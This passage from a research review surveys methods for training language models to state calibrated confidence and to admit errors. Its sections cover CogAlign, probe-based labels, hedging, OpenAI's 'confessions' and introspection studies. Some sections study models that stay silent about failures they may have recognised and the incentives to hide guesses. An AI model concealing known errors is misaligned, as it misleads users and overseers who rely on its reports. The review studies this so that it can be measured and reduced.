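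The HotpotQA result may be weak evidence of self-knowledge. The researchers removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model could do well by noticing that the prompt lacked the information needed to answer.

The Brier score rewards an accurate confidence figure whatever its source. If a model's exact dates for minor botanists are right 15% of the time, and the model has learned this rate, it scores well by stating 15% confidence for all of them. It would score better if it could tell which half had a 25% chance of being right and which half had a 5% chance, since the average penalty would fall from 0.128 to 0.118. So training on this score encourages a model to use an inner signal of error, along with any other clue that helps.

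Later methods change what the model is rewarded for. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sets targets that balance a model's success rate on a question against whether the particular answer was right.

### Targets based on an inner estimate

Observed accuracy is zero for a model that gives ten different wrong dates for Ellery and for one that gives the same wrong date ten times, though the second seems much surer. Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, therefore built a target meant to capture the model's inner confidence. Their method, CogAlign, samples ten answers to each question. If none is right,

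target = 0.25 × (1 − share of refusals) × (1 − spread of the wrong answers)

where the spread is the entropy of the wrong answers, scaled so that ten different ones give 1. Ten identical wrong dates have a target of 0.25, and ten different ones have a target of 0. If some answers are right, the target is the share of right answers plus a bonus that grows with the spread of the others. For the ten replies about Ellery in the earlier example, three of which were right, the target is about 0.35. Training rewards the model for stating a confidence close to the target and adds a smaller bonus for a right answer.

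Under this approach, a model should sound more confident when it consistently makes the same mistake than when its guesses vary. This may describe the model better, but it warns readers less effectively about the errors that are hardest to detect. The "inner" estimate also comes from graded outputs, not hidden states.

On questions like those in training, CogAlign cut the ECE of Llama-3-8B from 0.265 to 0.075 and raised its AUROC from 0.594 to 0.642. On four unfamiliar sets, the average ECE fell from 0.275 to 0.066. This drop is weak evidence of transfer, because the model's accuracy on those sets was between 59% and 78%, not far from its 70% on the familiar ones. Stating 70% confidence for every answer would also have given an average ECE of 0.066. The rise in average AUROC from 0.56 to 0.65 is better evidence that the model had learned something about individual answers. Mistral-7B gained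 more, from 0.57 to 0.69. Li and colleagues write that CogAlign beat every alternative for Llama on unfamiliar data, but on sports questions another method had both a lower ECE and a higher AUROC.

They also compared questions that the model always answered correctly with questions on which its ten answers were all wrong and widely scattered. After training, its average confidence was 9.1 out of 10 on the first kind and 5.4 on the second, for which the targets were below 0.5. The comparison left out questions on which the model kept repeating one wrong answer.

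In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on a reasoning model's hidden states, at the point between the reasoning and the answer, to predict whether the answer would be right. They then replaced the confidence figures in the model's replies with the probe's estimates and fine-tuned the base version of the model on 10,000 edited replies. In one reply, Qwen3-14B said with 85% confidence that York was the first British city to be a European City of Culture. The right answer was Glasgow, and the edit lowered the confidence to 66%.

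For comparison, they trained another copy in the same way but used observed accuracy as the label. The familiar questions in the table are trivia, and the figures for unfamiliar questions are averages across three other sets of factual questions.

| Source of the label | ECE, familiar | AUROC, familiar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no new labels | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
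| Observed accuracy | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Probe | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |

This was a harder test of transfer than CogAlign's, because the original model's accuracy fell from 73% on familiar questions to 26% on unfamiliar ones. A constant confidence level that matched accuracy on the familiar questions would have been far too high on the unfamiliar ones.

Observed accuracy was the more accurate label for the training questions, but training on it produced the worse model. To find out why, Xi and colleagues made hybrid labels that took their ranking from one source and their values from the other. The unfamiliar ECE was 0.145 with the probe's ranking and 0.233 with the ranking from observed accuracy. They suggest that a model can learn the probe's ranking because its hidden states already encode it, but has to memorise whatever part of observed accuracy those states don't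 encode. This result is indirect but fairly good evidence that the confidence figures a model learns to give draw on its hidden states.

The signal they draw on is limited, though. The probe mostly separated questions the model could answer from questions it couldn't. Its AUROC was only 0.65 when comparing different answers to the same question, and using it to choose an answer was hardly better than a majority vote. Orgad and colleagues had more success choosing answers this way on Mistral. On multiple-choice questions where the model picked the same wrong answer however the researchers ordered the options, the probe's average estimate was 0.67. Readers would get no warning of such errors from a model trained to state that estimate.

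Cacioli's follow-up, *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, also used a probe to set the targets, in eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In models with up to 32 billion, the trained confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. At 70 billion, the reported recovery was 66%, and it appeared in the probabilities of the confidence tokens, which users don't see. Cacioli could also add or remove the effect of training by patching activations at the position where the model writes its confidence, which left 83% of answers unchanged. This supports the idea that training had repaired a connection between an existing internal signal and the stated confidence.

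Sarfati and colleagues left open whether training a model to state its inner estimate would sharpen or degrade that estimate. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) partly answers this question. It found that training a model's stated confidence left most of the model's representations intact and sharpened a confidence-related structure that the pretrained model already had. Training a model to emit a special marker when uncertain changed its late layers much more.

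### Training hedges and admissions

A model that reports its confidence accurately as a number may still word its answers in a tone that doesn't match. Eikema and colleagues train the wording directly. They add hedges to a model's own answers according to how much its answers vary when the question is repeated, then fine-tune the model on the result. They aim to change the wording without changing the distribution of answers. Because the hedges depend on variation, a wrong date that the model gives every time would still get no hedge.

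In December 2025, OpenAI published work on "confessions", in which a model writes a separate report and training rewards that report only for honesty. Admitting a guess therefore carries no penalty, which removes a reason to hide it. But the reward can't help a model report an error if its internal signals don't indicate that the answer is wrong.

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied how often a model admits its failures when training doesn't reward it for doing so. They started with a small Qwen model that had already learned to report its failures on an arithmetic puzzle, then trained it 20 times, rewarding it only for solving the puzzle. The share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

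Very small changes in computation could cause these differences. When Feng and colleagues kept the data and random seed fixed and changed only details of how the computer rounded its arithmetic, admission rates still ranged from 19% to 85%. Use of the phrase "Thanks for the question" varied just as widely between runs when nothing in the prompt determined it, but when a marker in the prompt did, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

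A model's silence about a failure is poor evidence that it failed to notice. Most models reached a point where a report could begin, but some then admitted nothing. When the researchers inserted the paragraph break that normally came before a report, models admitted failures more often and more consistently. Adding a message that the answer was wrong did not further improve consistency. The researchers say these results don't show whether a silent model missed its error or recognised it without saying so.

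### Self-access or learned difficulty

If a model reports 15% confidence in its date for Ellery's birthday only because such dates are usually wrong, an outsider who had seen its past results could have given the same figure. To test whether a model can also use its own internal state, researchers compare how well it predicts its own errors with how well an equally capable model with the same information predicts them. If the first model can use its internal state, its predictions should be more accurate.

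Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained two large models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict whether Llama would answer a multiple-choice question correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. The researchers conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

That comparison is weaker than it seems because Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have done just as well as either model. Xiao and colleagues have better evidence. They trained a smaller model on the combined records of eight models, and it predicted those models' errors better than predictors trained on a single model's record, with an AUROC 0.041 higher on average. Much of the skill evidently carries over from one model to another, which fits the idea that the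 predictors learn how difficult questions are.

Outsiders may also predict a model's errors well because models tend to fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most cases, a probe on a model's own states predicted its errors no better than a probe on another model's states. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so signs that one would fail were also signs that the other would.

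Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the probe on the model's own states now had a small but consistent advantage, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. It had no advantage on mathematics. Selecting these questions probably exaggerates the advantage, because an outside probe that relies on its own model's chances of success is bound to be misled on them. But only information specific to that model could mislead the probe in this way. So hidden states do seem to hold some private information about factual recall, though they didn't test whether a model's words reflect it.

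Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what ten models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. The models made these predictions before answering, through a trained probe rather than in words. After training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidence.

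On questions close to the training data, such as new arithmetic problems, the predictions followed actual accuracy. On more distant subjects, they followed how consistently the model chose the same answer, right or wrong. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on some medical topics and tested on others, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with this consistency and at 0.81 with accuracy. It gave high estimates to many questions on which it consistently chose a wrong option.

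Yax and colleagues compare the first ability to an outsider's knowledge of the model's record, and the second to the model's first-person reading of its own state. The second comparison needs more support, because they didn't check whether another model could predict the same consistency. If that comparison is right, the part of self-knowledge that transfers best to new subjects is also the part that fails on consistent mistakes.

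Other experiments test whether models have access to their own states at all. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own answers, such as the second letter of an animal they would name. If a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, it should predict "a" 70% of the time. Models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same record of that behaviour. However, Ashuach and colleagues note that the advantage was often limited to simple tasks and didn't reliably extend to new ones.

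In one apparent success, a model correctly reported its own temperature setting after writing a sentence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) had other models judge the temperature from the same prompt and sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the first model did no better than the others, and its reports followed the style of the sentence instead of the real setting.

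More recent results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped predict its behaviour in other cases more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. This held even when the other model was stronger, and for models that write no hidden reasoning. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.
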